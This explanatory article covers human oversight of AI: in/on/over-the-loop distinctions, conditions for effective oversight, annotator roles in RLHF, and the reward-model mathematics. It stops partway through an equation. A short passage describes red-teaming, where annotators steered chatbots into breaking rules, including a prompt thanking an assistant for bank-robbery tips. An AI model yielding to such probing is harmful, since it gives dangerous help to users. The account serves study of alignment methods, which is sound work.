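# Human-in-the-loop safeguards in AI: annotators, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human review and human rights impact assessments

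## What does it mean to have a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect, such as a radiologist who has to sign a computer's reading of a scan before it reaches the patient. Many people use the phrase more loosely, for any human part in building or running a system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), for example, defines people as in the loop if they give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data. That definition includes both a clerk who can reject a machine's recommendation and a contractor who labelled a few thousand records two years before the machine went into service. Both may make the system safer, but they do different jobs and neither can replace the other.

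A related term, human oversight, means monitoring an AI system, judging its outputs and being able to change or stop them. Lawmakers rely heavily on this idea. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use.

### Training, deployment and agents

Developers build a modern AI system by training a model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They run examples through a program with a very large number of adjustable values and change those values until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The desired outputs often have to be specified by annotators, people paid to label data or to write, compare or grade outputs. An annotator might mark a photograph as showing a cyclist, or read two replies from a chatbot and pick the better one.

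Deployment starts when an organisation puts the trained model to work on real cases. The model's learned values then normally stay the same until someone retrains it, so preventing a particular bad result means catching the output that would cause it. A reviewer is a person who checks a deployed system's output or proposed action and can reject it.

Some deployed AI systems, called agents, carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running commands or changing files. As Passi and Singh (2026) explain in *The Oversight Fallacy*, the user states a goal in ordinary language, a language model turns it into a plan, and software connected to other programs carries out the steps. The plan can change as errors turn up. The user therefore hands over both the task and what Passi and Singh call discretion, the judgement about how to do it. To give some of that judgement back, builders often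 let users require the agent to ask permission before consequential steps, such as deleting a file.

### A benefits office

A hypothetical city benefits office uses two AI systems: a model that reads each new claim and flags some as suspect, and a chatbot that answers claimants' questions about rules, documents and deadlines. People are involved at five points.

| Point of entry | What the person sees | When they act | What they can stop |
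|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling (annotator) | Old claims, or pairs of chatbot answers, with written guidelines | Months before deployment | No single output; they influence only what the model learns |
| Testing (tester) | Flags on claims kept out of training, trial conversations, error rates for different groups | Before launch and before each update | The launch, if the office has agreed that a bad result will delay it |
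| Case review (caseworker) | One flagged claim, the claimant's file, perhaps a reason for the flag | After the flag, before an investigation or refusal | The effect of that flag on that claim |
| Appeal (appeals officer) | The decision, the reasons for it and the claimant's own account | After the decision, often after the money has stopped | The decision from then on, though not the rent already missed |
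| Impact assessment (assessor) | The design of the whole scheme, test results, the views of people it affects | Before launch, ideally, and again during use | Nothing directly, unless the office has bound itself to act on the findings |

The case-review row lists nobody for the chatbot, whose answers go straight to the claimant. If a wrong answer persuades someone not to apply, the office never makes a decision they could appeal. Another weakness of appeals is that the claimant has to start them and know what to dispute.

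Amsterdam built a similar flagging model. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, describes "Smart Check", which flagged some applications for social assistance as worth investigating. The city trained it on historical data and gave it 15 data points on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. In the pilot, from April to July 2023, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. An employee handling an unflagged application could still send it for investigation, so staff could overrule the model either way. Staff also received instructions and training to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

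The city reported that its own analysis found the model fairer between groups than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic, but this did not last. According to a Rainforest Journalism Fund summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city had already revised the model once because tests showed bias. Some bias remained in the pilot, including against women, and the city abandoned the system. A caseworker reviewing one file could hardly have seen this bias. It shows when a tester or assessor counts across many files, and review by three careful employees in a row does not replace that work.

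### In, on and over the loop

The caseworker in the invented office is in the loop because a flag has no effect until she acts on it. A supervisor who watched a sample of the chatbot's conversations and could switch it off would be on the loop. Writers on military, aviation and vehicle systems usually use "on the loop" to mean that a person could intervene but does not have to, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humanwashing*.

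One way to tell whether a person is in the loop or on it is to see what happens by default when they are away. Flagged claims wait until the caseworker returns, but the chatbot keeps answering without its supervisor. An office can change this default without changing the model. If a flagged claim goes to the investigators automatically after two days unless the caseworker objects, she has moved from in the loop to on it, though her job title may not have changed.

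"Over the loop" has a less settled meaning. Some people use it to mean the same thing as "on the loop". Others use it for someone who doesn't handle individual cases, such as the head of the benefits office, but who sets the limits within which the model runs and decides whether it should run at all.

None of these phrases fits the annotator well, since each describes a system already in operation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) instead divides oversight by when it happens, which can be while people design a system, while it runs, or when they inspect it afterwards. Testing happens during design, case review while the system runs, and appeals during later inspection. An impact assessment may be repeated at each stage.

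### Three jobs under one name

Part of the confusion is historical. Mitchell and colleagues say the phrase "human in the loop" merges traditions from aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. They sketch this history in only one sentence, but it explains a good deal about why people misunderstand each other.

In aviation, the pilot is there to prevent harm, watching for trouble while the machine flies and taking over when necessary. The pilot has to keep track of what the machine is doing, and research in the field is largely about how easily people lose track. In 1995, human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators who have been passively watching an automated process perform poorly when they have to take over from it.

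In the debate over autonomous weapons, to which Human Rights Watch contributed *Losing Humanity* in 2012, the person has a different task, which is to authorise or refuse an action. Who decides matters here, even if the machine would have picked the same target. Wilson and colleagues cite Eggert, who groups the problems with "meaningful human control" of weapons under compliance, dignity and responsibility. Better software would not obviously solve the problems of dignity and responsibility.

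Finally, machine learning researchers wanted people in the loop for the data they provide. A person in this kind of loop answers questions or corrects outputs, and the developers use the responses to improve the model. There may be no harm to prevent or action to authorise at that moment.

The benefits caseworker can do all three jobs with a single click. When she marks a flagged claim as ordinary, she spares the claimant an investigation, refuses permission for one and, if the office keeps her answers for retraining, supplies a label. The jobs have different requirements. She needs time and suspicion of the machine to prevent harm, the standing to answer for the result to authorise it, and mostly consistency across similar cases to supply a good label. If she is tired and approves the flags without much scrutiny, the next version of the model may learn that they were right. Mitchell and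 colleagues describe a feedback loop of this sort.

With AI agents, the jobs fall to the user. Suppose the office replaces its chatbot with an agent that requests documents, updates files and books interviews, and a caseworker starts it each morning. She wants the work finished, but she also has to respond to the agent's requests for permission and notice if it has altered the wrong file. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with this double role of user and overseer.

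### What the metaphor hides

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor altogether for systems that make or support decisions. Their argument starts from remote-controlled machinery. In an early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, sensors send information one way and instructions travel back to the motors, forming an actual loop that can include a person. The everyday expression "keep me in the loop" has a much weaker meaning, that a colleague wants to hear the news but does not normally expect to act on it.

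They argue that a decision system has no return path. Information arrives from many places and a decision comes out, but nothing routinely flows back to the sources. Calling such a system a loop lets readers imagine control where there may be only information. They use the term "humanwashing", after greenwashing, for this kind of language, which presents a product in the best light by mentioning a person without saying what the person does. They accept that systems that learn from people's corrections do contain a loop, but point out that nobody designed those loops to provide oversight.

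The objection fits the benefits office fairly well, because a claim moves in a line from file to flag to caseworker to decision. An appeal does send a decision back for correction, but it depends on the claimant's persistence and leaves the model unchanged. The argument is strong as a complaint about language, but it doesn't show that a caseworker who reads the file and clears a wrong flag achieves nothing. Wilson and colleagues have not yet measured how the phrase affects people, but they propose surveys and workplace observation of the people it describes. Passi and Singh similarly object that the phrase makes it seem as though putting a person somewhere in the workflow were enough to provide supervision.

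### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions a person needs to meet to do this, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met.

The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that somebody can disregard the ranking. A mere observer lacks causal power, and so does a person with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The benefits caseworker formally has it because she can clear a flag, but whether she has it in practice depends on her managers. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment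 offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to change the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, records that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

The person also needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which they must decide. The caseworker has to know roughly what the model can and cannot detect, what this flag is based on, and what will happen to the claimant if she lets it stand. She does not need perfect knowledge, but she would learn very little from a bare label reading "suspect", and if she sees only flagged claims, she cannot learn what the model misses.

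A person also needs self-control, which means being able to choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take away this ability, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. A caseworker on her sixtieth file of the day is in a similar position, even if she started the day with good intentions.

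The last condition is that the overseer's intentions fit her role, which means that she wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to the other interests at stake. Malice is the obvious failure, but a conflict of roles is probably more common. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must correct unfairness in a hiring system but is also answerable for inviting only the best candidates. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019 based on matched income data, is a real case. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many notices went out without proper review. The invented office would have the same problem if it paid its caseworkers according to how much money they recovered from fraud.

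Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. A caseworker whose manager forbids her to clear flags lacks causal power, so on this account she is not morally responsible for the wrong flags. Her organisation may still blame her. Passi and Singh use the established term "moral crumple zone" for people in that position.

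The conditions are matters of degree, and calling oversight "effective" means that it is effective enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, though an office manager would want to know. Passi and Singh give a different list for AI agents: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They separate seeing what an agent is doing from understanding it in general, a sensible change for a system that takes many steps out of sight. Their list omits motive, which looks like a gap when the overseer is also the user who wants the task done.

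### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Policy documents often call for oversight that is meaningful, effective, or both. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, but the EDPS defines them separately. It considers oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and that person has the power and position to monitor the system in substance rather than as a formality. It considers oversight effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm.

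The definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions, but the difference in emphasis is useful. An office can make a case that its oversight is meaningful by describing the caseworker's authority, training and time. To show that it is effective, the office has to count how many flags were wrong, how many of those she cleared, and how many correct flags she cleared by mistake. Amsterdam states in its register entry that there was "meaningful human intervention" before any decision, and supports this by describing the sequence of employees, the work instructions and the training. This is evidence of how the oversight was arranged, but the entry doesn't include how many mistaken flags the employees caught.

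### The same test for an annotator

Sterz and colleagues wrote their conditions for overseers, but they say the definition is broad enough for many other roles in making and running AI. Suppose the invented office's supplier hires annotators to mark 20,000 old claims as suspect or ordinary, following guidelines the office has approved.

The annotator fails on causal power, at least for any output that reaches a claimant. She finishes her work before the claim exists. Her label is one of 20,000, and she could not say which flag it helped to produce. The annotators have a great deal of power together, because their labels determine what the model will treat as suspect, but no single annotator has that power. Her knowledge is also limited, because she sees an old record and the guidelines but not the claimant, the finished model or how the office will use it. Her self-control is similar to the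 caseworker's, and long hours or a punishing pace will affect them both.

An annotator's good intentions may not protect the people a model affects. A good annotator applies the guidelines consistently, and that may be all her role requires. If the guidelines treat frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud, her careful labels train the model on that assumption, which harms people who move often because they are poor. If she labels against the guidelines to protect them, a quality check may well discard her answer as an error.

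Better pay or training could improve an annotator's labels, but neither would give her a say over a deployed output. Still, the annotators' labels influence how the model handles every claim it reads, including those it never flags and no enforcement officer sees, whereas the caseworker affects only the claims she handles. Where annotators have graded the chatbot's answers, their preferences also shape replies that claimants receive without anyone reviewing them first.

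## What do annotators do, and whose judgement do they supply?

Chatbot annotators may write answers for the model to imitate, choose between its answers, check them for broken rules, try to provoke bad behaviour or fill in grading forms. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each described some of this work in detail in 2022 papers, which also show how differently the three laboratories understood what they were asking annotators for.

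### The tasks

The most direct task is writing a model answer, or demonstration. If a claimant asks the benefits office's chatbot whether a student grant counts as income, the annotator writes the reply the chatbot ought to give, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model meant to follow written requests. Annotators made up most of these prompts themselves, because few people were yet sending OpenAI's models plain instructions. Half of their answers to these prompts were 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer.

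An annotator who compares answers picks the better one and doesn't write any herself. She might choose a reply that explains how the office treats student grants over one that is friendlier but vague. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt at once, because one ranking gives many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine.

When annotators only choose the better answer, they don't record what was wrong with the losing one. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could support its answers with evidence from the web. They asked annotators about each rule separately. One rule forbade financial advice but allowed answers to general questions about investment. If Sparrow told a user to buy a particular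 fund, the annotator would mark that rule as broken, however useful the rest of the conversation was.

Some annotators try to make a model misbehave, which developers call probing or red-teaming. DeepMind showed participants one rule, told them to lead Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether they had succeeded. They reported success in 8 per cent of these conversations. Anthropic's annotators also did red-teaming, as Bai, Jones and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The company suggested, for example, thanking the assistant for yesterday's tips on robbing a bank and asking for more. At each turn the annotator chose the more harmful of two replies, so the conversation got steadily worse and exposed more of what the model would do. Bai and colleagues later advised other developers against choosing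 the more harmful reply, because it produced few examples of how to handle such a conversation well.

A grading rubric is a list of criteria that annotators score separately for each answer. OpenAI's annotators gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and made eleven yes-or-no judgements, such as whether it invented facts or denigrated a protected group. In an earlier version of the form, they judged whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because annotators had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the answer.

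Somebody also has to write the criteria that annotators apply. DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules after reading earlier work on the harms of language models, and consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. They kept each rule short enough for an annotator to understand without reading the others.

### One comparison, from the instructions to the dataset

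Anthropic asked annotators to choose the more helpful and honest of two replies from its assistant. For example, an annotator might ask how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, a case from the company's longer instructions. One reply suggests bringing the animals together slowly and giving each a safe place to retreat to. The other quotes a statistic about quarrelling pets and recommends feeding them side by side at every meal. The annotator would pick the first, since the instructions gave the second as an example of wrong advice with made-up figures.

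The annotator also marked how strongly she preferred the reply she chose. Anthropic left out comparisons marked with the weakest preference. For the rest, it recorded only which reply she preferred, so a modest preference counted as much as an overwhelming one. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Many projects check their annotators' work. Researchers carefully label a small sample, mix those items into everyone's tasks, and see whose answers match these "gold" labels. They also give some items to several people and measure how often they agree. Bai and colleagues found such checks hard with open-ended conversations. When they had annotators review each other's work, people who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because the choice between replies was harder. The researchers instead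 spot-checked how well annotators wrote, conjecturing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of the replies.

The comparison about the dog could therefore enter the dataset without a second person looking at it, and the dataset would not show whether another annotator would have chosen the other reply. It would join about 44,000 other helpfulness comparisons from the first stage of collection, which Anthropic used to train a reward model. The model gives any reply a number predicting how much people would prefer it. To save money, OpenAI also collected only one person's judgement for most comparisons.

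### Extension, evidence and authority

Suppose an annotator marks a benefits chatbot's reply as offensive because it tells a claimant to try harder to find work, and a researcher at the supplier thinks the reply is fine. Should the researcher change the chatbot? Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on what the annotator is there to contribute, which developers rarely make explicit. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training a model towards outputs that a learned score of human preference rates highly.)

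Under the extension model, annotators answer as the designers would if they had time to judge every case themselves. The designers can overrule an annotator without giving a further reason, because the annotator was trying to reproduce the designers' view.

On the evidence model, an annotator's answer may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a reply states the benefit rules correctly, or about public opinion, such as whether most people in the city would take offence. It would be irrational for the researcher to ignore this evidence, because it is about something other than the researcher's own opinion.

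On the authority model, who the annotators are gives the researcher a reason to change the reply, even if the researcher still thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature". To have this authority, they must be a random or representative group of the population, which a lone contractor is not, and the developer probably has to consent to being bound by them.

One objection is that the developer hires the annotators, chooses the questions and can dismiss any of them. Coyne replies that governments also set up the independent agencies that supervise them, and that a developer could stay out of the process once it was running. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but independent agencies usually have some legal protection against a minister who dislikes their findings, and annotators would need something similar.

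The models lead to different ways of running the work:

| Model | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' gold labels, or agreement between annotators | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | A single verdict is usually enough |
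| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

The last two columns follow from how each model treats disagreement. Suppose seven out of ten annotators find the reply offensive. If there is a fact to discover, the other three are probably wrong, and a majority vote removes their errors. Three independent annotators who are each right 70 per cent of the time will produce a correct majority about 78 per cent of the time. But if the supplier wants to know what the public thinks, the seven-to-three split is the finding, and recording only "offensive" discards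 part of it. Low agreement is not a sign of poor work in that case, because a representative sample of a divided city will include people who disagree.

Coyne thinks developers cannot combine extension with authority, because screening people for agreement with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, unless the designers themselves want to follow an outside standard. For example, a supplier that wants its chatbot to respect local ideas of politeness can extend its own judgement by hiring people who know those ideas well.

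### InstructGPT: screening for agreement

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They looked for about 75 per cent agreement but did not treat this as a strict limit. They also graded applicants' replies to delicate prompts and asked them to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Once work began, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

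Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and by proxy to OpenAI's. Coyne treats this as a clear case of extension. But they also named other influences, including the preferences of the annotators and of the customers who sent in prompts. Many of those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

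Still, the instructions support Coyne's reading. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also told them to reward humility about uncertain matters, which the researchers suspected had taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome.

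The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing between two answers at random. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers, without screening, to judge the finished models, and they agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time. The screened group was therefore no more consistent, although OpenAI had screened for agreement with its researchers rather than among annotators.

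The researchers also divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for the four groups they were trained on. Replacing some annotators with others from the pool would probably have changed little. But everyone in the pool had passed the same screening and followed OpenAI's instructions, so we can't tell from this result how people outside it would have judged.

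### Anthropic's assistant: leaving the words open

A month later, Bai and colleagues described nearly the opposite approach. They did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so they mostly let annotators interpret the words for themselves. They did not select annotators for agreement with the researchers, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classifies this as evidence.

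Roughly 20 people accounted for about 80 per cent of the data, and the researchers later sent high-priority tasks to a select group of around 30. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63 per cent of the time, which they called poor. This is a different measure from InstructGPT's 72.6 per cent, which is agreement among annotators. It is also hard to interpret on the evidence model, because the annotators may have been unreliable or may have noticed things the researchers missed.

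On factual matters, the annotators' unreliability seems to be at least part of the answer. They often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. It is much harder to test whether they were worse than the researchers at judging tact or kindness.

Anthropic also gave annotators more direction than its general description suggests. In the longer instructions, it went through examples of terrible and great replies and told annotators never to reward false claims. Researchers wrote to the select group every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they discussed difficult cases. An annotator who followed all this would have had a fairly good idea of what Anthropic wanted.

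### Sparrow: judging against rules

Coyne also places Sparrow in the evidence category, because whether a reply breaks a rule sounds like a factual question. DeepMind gave annotators an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks, and showed any web evidence next to Sparrow's answer so they could check it. Annotators still disagreed about some violations. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that some requirements were ambiguous, and that annotators often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

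Describing annotators' judgements as evidence probably leaves out part of the arrangement. Sparrow's annotators supplied evidence about whether the chatbot obeyed its rules, but DeepMind's researchers chose those rules. One rule forbade Sparrow to claim feelings or opinions, which settled a debatable question about how a chatbot should talk before any annotator was involved. Coyne argues similarly that designers of constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles, build their own preferences into those principles when they choose fairly specific ones. Sparrow's rules were specific too.

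### When the models conflict

Coyne describes three ways in which confusion about the annotator's role can spoil the work. The first is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. If a supplier wants to learn what the city's residents find offensive but dismisses annotators who disagree with its staff, it will learn mainly what its staff think. Coyne finds milder cases in Anthropic's Slack discussions, which mixed the researchers' views into the annotators' judgements, and in OpenAI's questions about which groups' sensitivities applicants could recognise. The complaint about OpenAI seems weaker, because the researchers said they wanted annotators sensitive to different groups' preferences, and Coyne's own exception allows designers to extend a wish of that kind.

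Fragmentation happens when instructions leave annotators unsure whose standard to apply. OpenAI asked them to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. One annotator might apply what she takes to be company policy, another her own conscience, and a third her idea of what most people think. The reward model then learns from a mixture of these standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain low agreement between annotators, but offers no experiment to test it. OpenAI did define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples, and all 19 annotators who answered its survey said the instructions were clear about what they were supposed to do. But they could each have been confident while applying different standards. Researchers could help settle this by giving matched groups of annotators the same outputs and telling only one group whose standard to use.

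Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of the process doesn't match how it works. Coyne considers it particularly serious because the models divide responsibility differently. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the designers are fully responsible for the result. If annotators supply evidence or hold authority, the designers have some reason not to interfere and can share responsibility with them.

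A developer could take advantage of this. Imagine that the benefits chatbot's insulting reply reaches the newspapers, and the supplier answers that an independent panel had rated such replies as acceptable. If the supplier had picked panel members who agreed with its own staff and had discussed the hard cases with them, the panel's approval was the supplier's own. The public would still put part of the blame on the annotators, for a decision they hadn't been free to make. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting the existing term "agency laundering".

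Accusing OpenAI of this over InstructGPT would be unfair, since the researchers said openly that their own preferences shaped the data. Anthropic comes closer to deserving the accusation because it said its annotators interpreted the words for themselves, but it published its detailed instructions in the same paper, so readers could compare them with that description.

### Who the annotators are

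Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's annotators could plausibly have represented the public. Of the 19 who answered OpenAI's survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and about nine in ten had a university degree. Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers, who produced most of its data, from the United States. In Anthropic's survey, 94 of 115 general annotators described themselves as white, as did 19 of the 28 in the select group. None of those 28 was 55 or older.

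How much it matters who the annotators are depends on their role. If they only extend the designers' judgement, resembling the designers is not a defect. If a developer is using them to measure public opinion, they need to match the public. For evidence about harm, Coyne thinks diversity matters more than exact proportions, since people in a particular situation may be the only ones who can foresee how a reply would hurt them. For example, a claimant who has lost her home may notice a problem in a chatbot's answer about rent arrears that financially secure annotators would miss.

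Coyne notes that suitably representative or diverse datasets are still fairly rare, because annotation is expensive and developers rely heavily on online crowdworkers. The PRISM alignment dataset, which Hannah Kirk and colleagues presented in 2024, tries to improve on this by providing participatory, representative and individualised feedback. "Jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, concerns how annotations are used after they are collected. It models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups should decide an output, and in what proportions. Coyne treats this as an example of authority. But because the developer picks the jury, they could also use the method to get the output they prefer.

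Annotators may also not know who they are working for. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, describes a 2023 investigation by The Verge into the labelling platform Remotasks. Workers in Kenya did not know that Scale AI owned the platform, and some did not know what their labels were for. These workers can still say whether a photograph contains a cyclist, but they can hardly reproduce the judgement of designers they cannot identify, except by following the instructions. It would also be strange to say that they represent the public and exercise power over a product when nobody has told them what it is.

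### Specialists and separate criteria

Privacy International distinguishes the general annotators who have done most labelling work from a smaller group of specialists, such as doctors who label medical data and lawyers who assess legal answers. According to Coyne, specialists make sense where there are facts to get right. A doctor can judge whether a medication dose is safe much better than a typical chatbot designer can, but has no special standing to decide whether the chatbot should sound cheerful or discuss a disputed election. For those questions, replacing a broad group of annotators with specialists could make the data worse, because the specialists are likely to be less representative.

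Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate criteria, each with its own annotators and its own way of combining their judgements. The developer could decide on tone. Experts would judge factual accuracy, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and a representative body would decide how to handle political controversy. Coyne cites a 2024 study by Hamish Ivison and colleagues as evidence that judging separate aspects of an answer works better than making one overall judgement.

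A detailed rubric can make such a division possible, but somebody must still decide how much each criterion counts. One reply to a claimant might be accurate but hurtful, and another kind but slightly wrong. Coyne suggests asking again whether designers, evidence or a representative body should settle the conflict. That only raises the same question about the weights, and a developer that sets them itself can override every annotator without changing any labels.

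## How does training on human feedback shape a model's behaviour?

Developers usually turn annotators' demonstrations and comparisons into changes in the model through RLHF, which relies on a reward model. The mathematics is short, and it explains why a chatbot can behave almost uniformly on a question that divided the people who trained it.

### From video clips to chatbots

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. Somebody has to write a formula for the reward, which is difficult for a task like cleaning a table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's choices instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair, typically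 in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward.

This saved much labour. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. But nearly all the feedback therefore came from a predictor of human judgement. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the program from exploiting its weaknesses.

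Five years later, OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text, and trained it in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers written by annotators. Annotators then ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. The final step, reinforcement learning, involved no human labelling: the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

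Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model) over those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The second, unscreened group of annotators had similar preferences.

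Results on other measures were mixed. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. It also got worse at some standard language tasks, which OpenAI largely corrected by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

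### How the reward model learns from disagreement

Suppose a claimant asks the benefits office's chatbot about a student grant. Reply A is detailed and reply B is brief. The reward model gives them the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. To connect scores with choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

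Here $e$ is the constant 2.718..., and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A leads by 1, it wins 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 3, about 95 per cent.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a quantity called the loss:

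$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, w_i) - r_\theta(x_i, l_i)\big)$$

There are $N$ comparisons. In comparison $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $w_i$ is the answer the annotator chose and $l_i$ is the one she rejected. $\theta$ stands for all the reward model's adjustable values, $r_\theta$ is the score it gives with those values, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is high when the model scores rejected answers much higher than chosen ones.

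Now suppose that six out of ten annotators prefer A. If $d$ is the gap $r_A - r_B$, the average loss on this pair is $-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$. This is lowest when $\sigma(d)=0.6$, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln(1.5)$, or about 0.405. A gap of 2 would fit the six annotators' choices better but the other four's much worse, raising the average loss from 0.67 to 0.93.

At this stage the reward model's scores still reflect the disagreement, because the small gap between them represents a narrow majority. Real datasets seldom contain ten judgements of one pair. OpenAI mostly collected one per pair, so the reward model had to use people's choices in similar cases to estimate how divided they were.

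### How six in ten becomes 98 per cent

The reinforcement learning step looks for a model that earns high scores without moving too far from where it started. The developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

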